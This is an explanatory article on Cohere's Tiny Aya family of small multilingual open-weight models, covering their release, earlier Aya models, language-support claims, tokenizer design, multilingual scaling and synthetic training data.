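# Tiny Aya: Cohere's small open-weight language models for about 70 languages

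## What Cohere released in February 2026

Tiny Aya is a family of five small language models that Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Toronto company Cohere, released on 17 February 2026. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Each model has 3.35 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size. Cohere built the models to work in about 70 languages, many of which have little text online, and to run offline on a laptop or phone. The models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone who accepts the licence, which rules out commercial use, can download the parameters.

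A small model has less capacity than a large one, and each added language competes for it. In 2024, Cohere's researchers thought this competition had held back an earlier Aya model almost four times as large as Tiny Aya. With Tiny Aya, Cohere is in effect betting that better data and training have since reduced the problem.

### The announcement in New Delhi

Cohere announced the models on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit, according to BusinessGhana's *Cohere launches a family of open multilingual models*. The summit ran from 16 to 20 February in New Delhi and was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau described it in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) as the first to take place in the Global South.

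Launch coverage singled out eight South Asian languages: Bengali, Hindi, Punjabi, Urdu, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Marathi. The setting, an AI summit in India, probably explains the emphasis. *India Hosts Global AI Summit 2026, Unveils 12 Indigenous AI Models* (2026) reports that the summit also featured 12 Indian-built models for the country's 22 official languages. Tiny Aya's language list includes nine of those 22, the eight above plus Nepali. It omits Kannada, Malayalam and Odia, each of which has tens of millions of speakers.

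According to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*, Cohere suggested that a university lab could use Tiny Aya for offline translation, or as a teaching tool in classrooms and community labs, without relying on a company's servers. Cohere had in mind regions where large-scale computing infrastructure "isn't always available". BetaKit names no school or lab already using the models. Cohere also has a commercial reason to care about languages. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told reporters that month that customers in Korea, elsewhere in Asia and in Europe value a model that is competent in their own language.

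Cohere trained the models on a single cluster of 64 Nvidia H100 chips, which it presented as a modest amount of computing. Developers can download them from Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama, three sites that distribute models, or use the chat versions through Cohere's paid platform. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report released on 12 March, presents the models as "an alternative scaling path" for multilingual AI that puts efficiency and balance between languages ahead of size. The figures in this account come from Cohere's other publications and outside research, not from the report's benchmark tables.

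### One base model and four chat models

A language model processes text as tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

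Training on a large amount of ordinary text produces a base model, which can only continue the text it is given. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* uses the example "The capital of Spain is", a fragment for the model to complete. A question is a less natural input because, in ordinary text, it is often followed by more questions. Post-training turns a base model into something people can talk to. Developers first show it prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt (preference training). In its documentation, Cohere sends the post-trained Global version a polite request, in French, for a short story in French.

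The table follows Cohere's *Tiny Aya*, the documentation page for the family.

| Model | Purpose | Parameters | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Base | Pretrained model for others to build on | 3.35 billion | 8k tokens |
| Tiny Aya Global | Best balance across languages and regions | 3.35 billion | 8k tokens |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Best for West Asian and African languages | 3.35 billion | 8k tokens |
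| Tiny Aya Fire | Best for South Asian languages | 3.35 billion | 8k tokens |
| Tiny Aya Water | Best for European and Asia-Pacific languages | 3.35 billion | 8k tokens |

Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Eight thousand tokens is roughly a dozen pages of English, and fewer pages in a language whose text the tokenizer splits into more tokens. The regional names indicate which languages a model emphasizes, but all five models cover the full list, so Fire still works in Swahili and Earth in Polish. BusinessGhana puts West Asia under Water, but Cohere's documentation and model card both put it under Earth. Cohere has since added a reasoning model of the same size.

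### Why most models are weaker outside English

The main cause is the supply of text. People speak more than 7,000 languages, yet 73% of the popular datasets for teaching models to follow instructions are primarily English, according to an earlier survey cited by Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) in *Aya Model*. Even xP3, a deliberately multilingual collection covering 46 languages, was 39% English. Models do best on the kind of text they learned from, so they do worse in languages with less data. The next stage, preference training, needs pairs of better and worse answers. Almost all the public sets of such pairs are in English, as Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aya Expanse*, and the few multilingual ones are often poor.

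Researchers call a language "low-resource" when there is little digital text for training models on it, largely regardless of how many people speak it. In the grouping that Üstün and colleagues use, Latin and Latvian are mid-resourced, while Gujarati, which has more than 50 million speakers, is two categories lower.

Tokenizers add a second disadvantage. A tokenizer trained mostly on English splits text in other languages into more, shorter pieces, so a model takes more steps to read or write the same sentence. Speakers of those languages wait longer and pay more for worse answers.

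Adding languages to the training data helps up to a point, because a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another (cross-lingual transfer). But the model has a fixed number of parameters, and past that point each added language leaves less capacity for the rest. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". The Aya models that preceded Tiny Aya took different approaches to the problem over two years.

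### From 101 languages to 23, and back up to 70

The first of them, now called Aya 101, came out on 13 February 2024 from Cohere for AI, later Cohere Labs. It had 13 billion parameters and followed instructions in 101 languages, 51 of them low-resource. Its best-known training data came from 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries, who spent eight months producing 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, according to *Aya Dataset* (2024). These pairs made up only about one in a thousand of the model's 203 million training examples. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) inferred from the project's description of the published collection that most of the rest came from templates and machine translation. The lab released both the model and the data under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

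The data did help. In seven languages, human evaluators preferred Aya 101 in 75% of comparisons with mT0x, which covers the same 101 languages but was trained on an older style of instruction data. Sara Hooker, who then led the lab, still called Aya 101 a "bandaid" in Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024). Her team named as one unsolved problem that models adapt badly to languages missing from their pretraining data. For example, volunteers had written prompts in Wolof, which is on Tiny Aya's language list, but the team left it out of Aya 101 because the base model, Google's mT5, had not been trained on it.

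Three months later, the lab chose to cover fewer languages. Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Aya 23*, described their model as an experiment in "depth vs breadth". It covered 23 languages instead of 101 and came in sizes of 8 and 35 billion parameters. They chose the 23 languages because Cohere's Command models had already been pretrained on them. GPT-4 judged the 8-billion-parameter version better than the larger Aya 101 in 82.4% of comparisons across ten languages, and worse in 14.3%. On grade-school mathematics in several languages, the Aya 23 family improved on Aya 101 by a factor of 6.6.

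Those numbers partly reflect the drop from 101 languages to 23. But Aya 23 also replaced mT5, which dated from 2020, with a much newer base model, and Aryabumi and colleagues list mT5's age as a serious weakness in its own right. Without a 101-language model on the new base, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from dropping languages. The change left Hindi as the only South Asian language and none from sub-Saharan Africa, though the 23 languages still reach about half the world's population.

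Aya Expanse, which SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024) reported on 24 October 2024, kept the same 23 languages as Aya 23 and similar sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Cohere's overview of the Aya project lists 101 languages for Aya Expanse, but the paper by Dang and colleagues lists 23. Cohere focused on post-training. It picked the best answer from several "teacher" models as training material, did preference training in many languages, and merged separately trained models into one. Dang and colleagues report gains over Aya 23 of up to 16% in language understanding and a factor of 1.8 in mathematics. A newer Command base model may account for some of those gains, but they also measured the preference stage separately, and it added 7.1% to the 8-billion model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B.

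The larger Expanse model won 54.0% of its comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice the parameters. Such win rates depend on the judge, which here was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team had dropped the cheaper GPT-4o-mini because it was biased towards Aya Expanse. Still, this step is a better precedent for Tiny Aya than the previous one, because quality rose while the number of languages stayed the same and the models did not get larger.

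Aya Vision added images in 2025. It again came in 8 and 32 billion parameters and covered 23 languages. *Equally Fluent in Many Languages* describes the model's aim as consistent understanding of pictures and text across those languages. The Aya line therefore stayed at 23 languages for almost two years after Aya 23.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Languages | Parameters per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
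| Aya 101 | February 2024 | 13 billion | 101 | 129 million |
| Aya 23 | May 2024 | 8 and 35 billion | 23 | 348 million and 1.5 billion |
| Aya Expanse | October 2024 | 8 and 32 billion | 23 | 348 million and 1.4 billion |
| Aya Vision | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | 23 | 348 million and 1.4 billion |
| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | 3.35 billion | about 70 | 48 million |

Tiny Aya keeps all 23 of Aya 23's languages and restores much of the coverage that Aya 23 dropped. It supports nine South Asian languages and ten from sub-Saharan Africa. The last column of the table divides parameters by languages, which is a crude measure because no parameter belongs to a single language and related languages share a good deal. By that measure, Tiny Aya has well under half the capacity per language of Aya 101, which its makers thought was spread too thin. If Tiny Aya does well, the reason must be its training,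 its data or the sharing between languages.

### How small 3.35 billion parameters is

Small multilingual models were common before Tiny Aya. According to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 family runs from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and covers 119 languages, while Google's Gemma 3 runs from 270 million to 27 billion and covers more than 140. Both families date from 2025 and include a 4-billion version, slightly larger than Tiny Aya, so developers could already get a model of about this size that nominally covered more languages. Cohere claims to offer better quality in the languages that such models often list as supported but handle badly. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to ability, since the 4-billion Qwen3 rivals a 72-billion model of the previous generation on several tasks.

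Tiny Aya is Cohere's smallest language model. *North Mini Code* describes a coding model named "Mini", which Cohere released later in 2026 and which has 30 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Tiny Aya. Command A+, from the same year, has 218 billion parameters, 65 times as many as Tiny Aya, of which 25 billion are active at a time. It supports 48 languages, compared with about 70 for Tiny Aya.

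Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, and the benefit of that small size depends on the devices people own. In May 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues wrote that models above 13 billion parameters were hard to use on consumer hardware. By November 2026, Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model on a laptop. Owners of good laptops can now run much larger models than Tiny Aya, so its size matters most on phones and on older or cheaper computers.

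## What it means for a model to support a language

Cohere's counts of the languages Tiny Aya supports vary. Cohere gives 70 in both the technical report's abstract and the documentation, but names only 67 in the documentation. In the base model's card, Cohere Labs writes "70+", with a focus on the same 67. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the lab on teaching Tiny Aya to reason, uses both "70+" and 67.

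Only the count of 67 can be checked against a list of names. The higher figure may include a few extra languages that the base model learned from but Cohere chose not to name, which would fit the words "with a focus on". Or Cohere may have counted some variants separately, such as simplified and traditional Chinese, or rounded up. Rounding is probably the best guess, because a later version of the model has built-in instructions that name exactly these 67 as its training languages. The model card also shows signs of loose editing. Its terms of use, for example, describe a model with 111 billion parameters, apparently left over from another card.

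The three missing names matter less than the word "supports", which can mean at least five things:

- The tokenizer covers the language, so it splits ordinary text into reasonably few tokens.
- The pretraining data contain a meaningful amount of text in the language.
- The post-training data contain prompts and good answers in the language.
- The model answers reliably in the language: it replies in the language of the question, fluently and usually correctly.
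- Someone has tested the model in the language and published the results.

A language can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. The four language counts in Mofakhami and colleagues' paper show how much such counts can differ.

| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "70+" | Languages that Tiny Aya supports |
| 67 | Languages with ordinary post-training data for the reasoning model |
| 60 | Languages in which the team tested the reasoning model |
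| 45 | Languages, including English, with worked examples of reasoning |

Only 42 languages have both reasoning examples and a test. Irish, Maltese and Punjabi have the examples but no test, and Danish, Latvian, Lao and Malagasy have neither. The other 18 have a test but no examples, including Wolof and Burmese but also Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch. This doesn't mean the model is worse at Spanish than at Maltese, because a gap in one kind of training data matters less for a language that has plenty of text elsewhere. The gap is more worrying for a language like Lao.

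### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Tokenizer coverage comes first in time, because developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Most use some version of a method called byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by counting:

1. Developers collect a sample of text and break it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. The 256 possible bytes are the first entries in the vocabulary.
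2. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample, such as "t" followed by "h".
3. The program adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token and replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample.
4. It counts again and repeats. "Th" may now combine with "e" to make "the". The process stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size, often 100,000 entries or more.

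The finished tokenizer splits new text into tokens by applying the same merges in the same order. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare word stays in several pieces.

Each merge joins the most frequent pair, so the mix of languages in the sample largely determines which languages get long tokens. Suppose a sample has 990,000 words of English and 10,000 of Amharic. An Amharic pair that occurs once in every 10 Amharic words appears 1,000 times. An English pair that occurs once in every 500 English words appears 1,980 times, so it becomes a token first. Thousands of fairly rare English fragments can enter the vocabulary before the most common Amharic ones.

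The standard encoding also puts Amharic and Khmer at a disadvantage. It uses one byte for a plain Latin letter but three for a character in the Amharic or Khmer script, so the program needs two merges just to reassemble one such character. Khmer writers also do not put spaces between words. Many tokenizers first cut text at spaces and merge only within the pieces, which keeps tokens roughly in line with words. In Khmer, a piece can be a whole phrase, so a token can contain parts of two words.

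If the vocabulary fills up before a script gets its merges, the tokenizer splits text in that script into shorter pieces, down to single bytes. It can therefore represent any language, including ones its builders didn't consider.

Suppose a 20-word English sentence takes 26 tokens, and its Amharic translation has 14 words of five characters each, 70 characters in all. A tokenizer built mostly from English might need two tokens for each Amharic character, or 140 in total, while one built with a fair amount of Amharic might need two for each word, or 28. The table assumes a device that writes ten tokens a second, a service that charges $1 per million tokens and a context length of 8,000 tokens. All these numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Tiny Aya.

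| | Tokens per sentence | Time to write it | Price of 100,000 sentences | Sentences that fit in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 2.6 seconds | $2.60 | 307 |
| Amharic, mostly English tokenizer | 140 | 14 seconds | $14.00 | 57 |
| Amharic, better tokenizer | 28 | 2.8 seconds | $2.80 | 285 |

In this example, the Amharic speaker with the worse tokenizer waits more than five times as long and can give the model less than a fifth as much text. Someone who runs the model on a phone isn't charged per token, but each token uses battery power. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers on multilingual models and on models for small devices, names output length as a key factor in energy use and notes that inefficient tokenization makes outputs longer in some languages.

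Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. A shared vocabulary usually raises it a little. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) compares a shared tokenizer for mainly Nordic languages with separate ones for each language. Each separate tokenizer did best on its own language, but the gap was small except for Icelandic, which was least represented in the shared vocabulary. The Swedish, Norwegian and Danish tokenizers also worked fairly well on one another's languages. A language with close relatives among the supported languages can use some of their tokens, but one with its own script, like Khmer or Amharic, can't.

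### What a better tokenizer can and cannot do

Before Cohere released Tiny Aya, its researchers Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*. They asked whether a tokenizer could make it easier to add languages to a model later, a quality they call "language plasticity". Salamanca and Abagyan are also the first two names on the Tiny Aya report, and Mofakhami and colleagues cite this line of work as the source of Tiny Aya's efficient tokenizer.

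The team compared tokenizers that covered only the main languages in a model's pretraining data with "universal" tokenizers that covered many more. They pretrained models with each kind, trained them further on new languages and compared their answers. Models with the universal tokenizer adapted better to the new languages and lost little performance in most of the original ones. The team reported a smaller gain for languages missing from both the tokenizer and the pretraining data. If these results hold generally, developers should reserve part of the vocabulary for a language even when they have little text for it yet, because they cannot easily change the tokenizer later.

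A larger study of tokenizers supports part of this advice and complicates the rest. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The models in their main comparison had the same design, 1.27 billion parameters and the same training text in 31 languages, and differed only in their tokenizers. They measured "bits per byte", the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

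Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made prediction worse in all 31 languages. The largest increase was 0.264 bits per byte, in Chinese, followed by 0.088 in Korean. Of 25 single changes the team tried, building the tokenizer from English alone was the most harmful. When the team extended the sample from six languages to all 31, prediction improved in 30 of them, and the change in English was smaller than the normal variation between training runs. These results favour including every language the model is meant to serve in the sample.

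Giving small languages a larger share of the sample did not help them. Meister and colleagues built one tokenizer that gave the largest shares to the languages with the least training text. Tamil got the largest share and had the largest rise, 0.267 bits per byte. The team suspects that the model saw too little Tamil to learn what the added tokens meant. The rise was about half as large when the model read each document once instead of two or three times.

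A tokenizer may split Tamil into fewer pieces and still leave the model worse at Tamil. Fewer tokens reduce the computation needed to process text, but it is less clear that they improve the model. After Meister and colleagues adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, the link between compact tokenization and good prediction was significant under only one of their four estimates.

The two teams seem to disagree about very broad tokenizers. Meister and colleagues also built tokenizers from text in far more than their 31 languages. In all four comparisons, prediction was worse with these tokenizers in the 183 languages they evaluated but left out of the model's training text. Abagyan and colleagues found a benefit from extra languages, but they measured it after further training in those languages, which Meister and colleagues did not do. Both results can be true if extra vocabulary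 is useless, or even harmful, until the model is trained on text that uses it. Meister and colleagues' models were also less than half the size of Tiny Aya, and the study mainly measured how well they predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of how well they answer questions.

Including a language in Tiny Aya's vocabulary reduces the computation needed to process its text and makes support for the language easier to add. It does not show that the model can use the language. It also does not show how Cohere divided the training text among the 67 languages or how good the model's answers are.

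### Wolof, Arabic and Sinhala

Wolof is the most widely spoken language of Senegal and one of the hardest on Cohere's list. It is written mostly in plain Latin letters, so even a poor tokenizer would rarely need more than one token per letter. Unlike the base model behind Aya 101, Tiny Aya's base model was trained on Wolof text, according to Cohere. The later reasoning model also had Wolof in its ordinary post-training data.

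Wolof still has very little text on the web. Mofakhami and colleagues sorted their 60 test languages into four groups by the number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Wolof is in the bottom group, whose languages have between 5,000 and 400,000 pages each. Languages in the top group each have at least 20 million.

The team tested the reasoning model in Wolof, so the language meets four of the five conditions if its tokenizer coverage is decent. It is harder to establish whether the model's answers are reliable. The answers in the team's school mathematics test are numbers, so a model can score well while writing clumsy prose. To grade open-ended writing, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and no human judges. That is reasonable for French, but Wolof has so little text that the grader may have some of the same weaknesses as the model it grades. A test result in Wolof is better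 than none, but only Wolof speakers could say whether they would trust the answers.

Arabic raises a different problem because the list has a single entry for all its varieties. Most books and news reports use Modern Standard Arabic, but people grow up speaking regional varieties, and a Moroccan and an Iraqi can find each other hard to understand. Researchers often treat these varieties as separate languages. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), for example, reports separate results for Standard and Moroccan Arabic. Cohere doesn't specify which variety it means, so Tiny Aya could support Standard Arabic but not Moroccan Arabic.

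Dialectal and Standard Arabic use the same script, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The data is more likely to be the problem, because formal writing is mostly in Standard Arabic. Tests can also miss the problem. If a Moroccan asks a question in dialect and the model replies in Standard Arabic, a test that checks only whether the reply is in Arabic will count it as a success.

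The number of supported languages depends partly on how Cohere separates one language from another. It lists Croatian and Serbian separately, as it does Malay and Indonesian, although speakers within each pair mostly understand one another. Arabic is a single entry, and if Cohere divided it in the same way, the list would easily pass 70.

Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, is not on the list. The pretraining data may include a few Sinhala pages, as often happens with web text, but Cohere does not claim to have trained on the language. But the instructions that come with Cohere Labs' *tiny-aya-en-thinker*, a version of the model that reasons in English, list the 67 names and then state that the model has "the ability to speak many more languages".

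The claim about "many more languages" may well be true of some. Afrikaans is missing from the list, but it is so close to Dutch that a model with good Dutch can probably hold a passable conversation in it. Sinhala is only distantly related to Hindi and has its own script, so the model has much less to transfer. Cohere's tests of its reasoning models don't show how well Tiny Aya handles such languages, because Mofakhami and colleagues excluded every benchmark language that it does not officially support.

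A developer in Sri Lanka may be able to add Sinhala to Tiny Aya. Cohere Labs presents the base model as a starting point for such work, and Abagyan and colleagues' results suggest that a broad tokenizer would help. The developer would still need to find enough Sinhala text and check how many tokens the tokenizer uses for it.

### Whether the list promises too much

A list of supported languages gives Lao and English one entry each, so a reader could easily assume that the model handles both about equally well. Language counts also make models look comparable when they are not. Miranda and colleagues mention Tiny Aya with 70 languages alongside Google's Gemma 3n with 140, as most surveys would, but the two companies may have counted different things.

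The number of languages a model supports does not reliably indicate how well it handles any one of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which is slightly larger than Tiny Aya, supports 201 languages, about three times as many. But in Mofakhami and colleagues' tests, it fell well behind Tiny Aya's reasoning model in the 15 languages with the least web text, when both had to reason in the user's language. However, Cohere's own researchers ran that comparison, and the Qwen model had not been trained to reason in those languages.

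Cohere does not promise that Tiny Aya will work as well in Lao, for example, as in English. In the base model's card, Cohere Labs warns that results may be less consistent in languages with less training text. It adds that factual errors are more likely in these languages and that the model may mishandle sarcasm, figurative language and cultural nuance in them.

The same card also claims "particularly notable performance on low-resource languages". The claim and the warning can both be true if "notable" means better than other small models and the warning means worse than Tiny Aya's own performance in English. Cohere Labs does not explain this, and many readers will see the claim but not the warning.

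The warning is also too general to act on. It leaves out which of the 67 languages count as "lowest-resource" and how much worse the answers get. Meister and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate tokenizers separately for each language a model is meant to serve, or at least for each group of languages with similar amounts of data. The same advice makes sense for the finished model. If the model card had a short table showing the amount of training text and the model's score for each language, a school in Laos could judge whether to try Tiny Aya without running its own tests.

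## How one small model is built to hold many languages

All of Tiny Aya's languages share the same 3.35 billion parameters, so a training step on Polish text adjusts parameters that the model also uses for Yoruba. This can help with Yoruba, because much of what a model learns from Polish, such as arithmetic or how to lay out a letter, is useful in any language. It can also damage some of what the model had already learned about Yoruba grammar. Whether a small model can hold 70 languages depends largely on which effect is stronger.

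After the release, Cohere ran a mentoring programme for outside researchers, and one team found some direct evidence of sharing between languages inside Tiny Aya. The team trained sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break the model's internal activity down into recurring patterns called features. According to Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), most features were common to many languages, and a much smaller set was specific to particular scripts or languages. The team also found large differences in how densely the model represents different languages, but no evidence that these explain how well it handles them. Shared features make transfer between languages possible, but this finding doesn't measure how much a language gains from it.

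### Transfer and competition between languages

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, credit the phrase "curse of multilinguality" to a 2020 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues. Dag and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets in its existing languages when developers add more, and fitted a formula to the results. For an ordinary model, the simplest version of the formula is:

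loss = floor + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a given language. N is the number of parameters, K the number of languages and D the number of training tokens in that language. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate from experiments. The floor is the loss from the part of language that no model could predict.

The term with N is the error from limited capacity. It shrinks as the model grows and, if φ is positive, rises as developers add languages. To keep it constant while doubling the number of languages, they would have to multiply the number of parameters by 2^(φ/α). The term with D is the error from too little text. If ψ is negative, this term falls as K rises, so text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in a given language.

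To fit the full formula, the team trained 64 models, each on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. They then compared the 12-language and 200-language models on the same 12 languages, at points where both had trained on equal amounts of text in each, so a shortage of text in those languages can't explain any difference. In ordinary models, going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.080 on average, which means the model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability.

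In the largest models of the main experiment, which used 590 million parameters for each token, covering 200 languages helped early in training and hurt later. This is probably because a model that has trained on little text in a language gains a lot from the others, and competition between languages begins to matter once the model has more to store.

A "mixture of experts" design removes most of the penalty. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only one or a few of them for each token. With 32 experts, the penalty fell by 83%, to 0.0135. But a device has to store all the experts, including those it isn't using. The largest model that Dag and colleagues trained used 1.15 billion parameters per token but stored 21.23 billion, which is more than six times Tiny Aya's total and too many for a model meant to run on phones. Cohere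 Labs gives a single parameter count in Tiny Aya's model card and mentions no experts, so Tiny Aya presumably doesn't use this design.

These results don't show how large Tiny Aya's own penalty is. It has almost six times as many parameters as the largest models in the main experiment and covers about a third as many languages as the most multilingual ones, and both differences should reduce the competition. But those models were trained on at most 32 billion tokens. Cohere probably trained Tiny Aya for much longer, and the penalty grew with training.

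A model can also get worse at many languages while its average loss stays the same. When Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 to 200 languages, they needed 1.92 times as much computing to return the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level. At that point, the model was still worse than before in 32 of the 50. A version with 2.32 times the computing matched or improved on the original in all 50.

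Developers can also change how often the model trains on each language. If a collection has 1,000 times as much English as Yoruba, they can raise each amount to the power of 0.3 before dividing up the training time, as Dag and colleagues did. The model then trains on only about eight times as much English as Yoruba. However, the Yoruba text soon runs out and has to be repeated. In the team's full formula, the first pass through a text counts in full and each later pass counts for less. Training on a language more often can therefore make up for part of a shortage of text, but not for a severe one.

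Languages seem to compete less in post-training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes on a growing number of languages, then tested them on mathematics and API calling, which means writing correctly formatted requests to other software. Results mostly improved or held steady with more languages, and low-resource languages gained the most. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose API calling got slightly worse after four or five languages.

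Mofakhami and colleagues found a similar result with Tiny Aya's base model. Its accuracy stayed about the same whether they taught it to reason in one, two or ten languages besides English. If this holds for other skills, pretraining is the main limit on how many languages Tiny Aya can hold, and adding a language to the post-training data is less risky than adding one in pretraining.

### How the attention layers save memory

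Tiny Aya is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model needs information from "keys" to continue with "are" instead of "is".

Attention works in four steps:

1. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value.
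2. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones.
3. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, with more weight for closer matches.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

As the model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the text and can take up too much memory on a phone.

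Tiny Aya reduces the cache by limiting how far back most layers reach. Cohere Labs' model card describes three layers with a "sliding window" of 4,096 tokens and a fourth with global attention. A model of this size normally has dozens of layers, so the pattern presumably repeats. In a sliding-window layer, each token can draw only on the tokens in that window, so the model can discard older cache entries, which a global layer keeps.

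An entry is the key and value of one token in one layer. At 8,192 tokens, three sliding-window layers hold 4,096 entries each and the global layer holds 8,192, for a total of 20,480. Four global layers would hold 32,768. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

| Length of text in tokens | Entries in four global layers | Entries in Tiny Aya's four layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
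| 4,096 | 16,384 | 16,384 | none |
| 6,000 | 24,000 | 18,288 | 23.8% |
| 8,192 | 32,768 | 20,480 | 37.5% |
| 32,768 | 131,072 | 45,056 | 65.6% |

The last row uses the length to which Mofakhami and colleagues later extended the base model, assuming they kept the same window. Conversations short enough to fit inside the window save no memory. The saving applies only to the cache, not to the parameters, which take up memory however short the text is.

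The two kinds of layer also treat word order differently. Attention alone does not account for order, so it would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in much the same way. The sliding-window layers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. If each position adds 10 degrees, the tokens at positions 5 and 8 are 30 degrees apart, and so are those at positions 105 and 108. The match between two tokens therefore depends on their content and the distance between them. Real models use many rotation speeds at once to distinguish both short and long distances.

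The global layer has no position embedding, so distance doesn't directly affect how well two tokens match. A question at the end of a long document can match a relevant name at the beginning as easily as one in the previous line. The global layer still gets information about word order from the earlier layers, which have already added it to each token.

This design reduces the computing resources needed to run the model. It has no features specific to multilingual models and no layers reserved for particular languages. Tiny Aya's ability in 70 languages depends on its tokenizer and, above all, its training data.

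Cohere trained Tiny Aya on a single cluster of 64 H100 chips, according to the news site OODA Loop. That isn't enough to work out how much computing the training took, which also depends on how long the chips ran. OODA Loop also doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, which normally takes far less computing. Still, the figure suggests that Cohere didn't need an enormous data centre, at least for the stages it covers.

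### Writing examples for languages that lack them

After pretraining, Tiny Aya can continue a text in Yoruba, but it still has to learn to answer questions in the language. In the model card, Cohere Labs lists the two usual stages for this, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Both need many examples, but people have written few in most of Tiny Aya's languages. Developers therefore use larger models to write or translate examples, known as synthetic data.

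The lab had relied on such data since Aya 101. Willison noted that the collection it published with that model had 513 million examples in 114 languages.

*UPDESH* (2025), a project that created training examples for 13 Indic languages, describes three ways to produce them: translation, backtranslation and retrieval. Translating English examples can bring over skills for which English has plenty of material, but the result may sound foreign. In backtranslation, developers start from existing text in the language and have a model write a prompt that the text would answer. In retrieval, they give a model passages by native speakers and have it base new examples on them. The last two methods produce more natural material, but they need a good supply of text, which a language like Wolof doesn't have.

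Cohere's researchers spent two years improving this process before Tiny Aya. They began with the choice of "teacher", the model that writes the answers. No single model writes best in every language, so *Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024) used a pool of nine. Every teacher answered each prompt, and a scoring model picked the best answer. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 on 70,000 such examples in seven languages. Its win rate was 28.1% higher than when it learned from the best single teacher.

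The gain was much smaller on tests with fixed answers, where the new data improved on the original Aya 23 by an average of 1.91%, compared with 0.98% for data from single teachers. GPT-4 judged the open-ended comparisons, and models trained on the new data wrote answers that were 14.1% longer. Automated judges often favour longer answers, so the win rates may overstate the improvement.

Picking one answer throws away anything useful in the others. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) instead had Cohere's Command A write a new answer from the best parts of five teachers' answers. They compared this method, called "Fusion-of-N", with picking the highest-scoring answer, and tested both on a model with 111 billion parameters.

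| Training data | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.8% | 82.0 |
| Best of five answers | 43.8% | 83.0 |
| Fusion of five answers | 46.3% | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having good synthetic data at all. Fusion added 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 21. It may help more in languages with less data: on factual questions about geography, it beat picking by 2.8 points in Swahili, which Command A doesn't officially support. But when Khairi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, fusion helped with translation but not with open-ended chat. These mixed results are the better guide to Tiny Aya, which is less than half the size of that model.

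Both methods improve the answers but don't change the prompts. If the prompts are translated from English, the model mostly learns to answer questions that English speakers ask. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A plain German translation of a prompt about Thanksgiving keeps the American holiday, and the answer lists American dishes. Replacing the English name with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, changes the answer to bread, fruit and potato dishes. A version adapted further to German culture is about Christmas instead.

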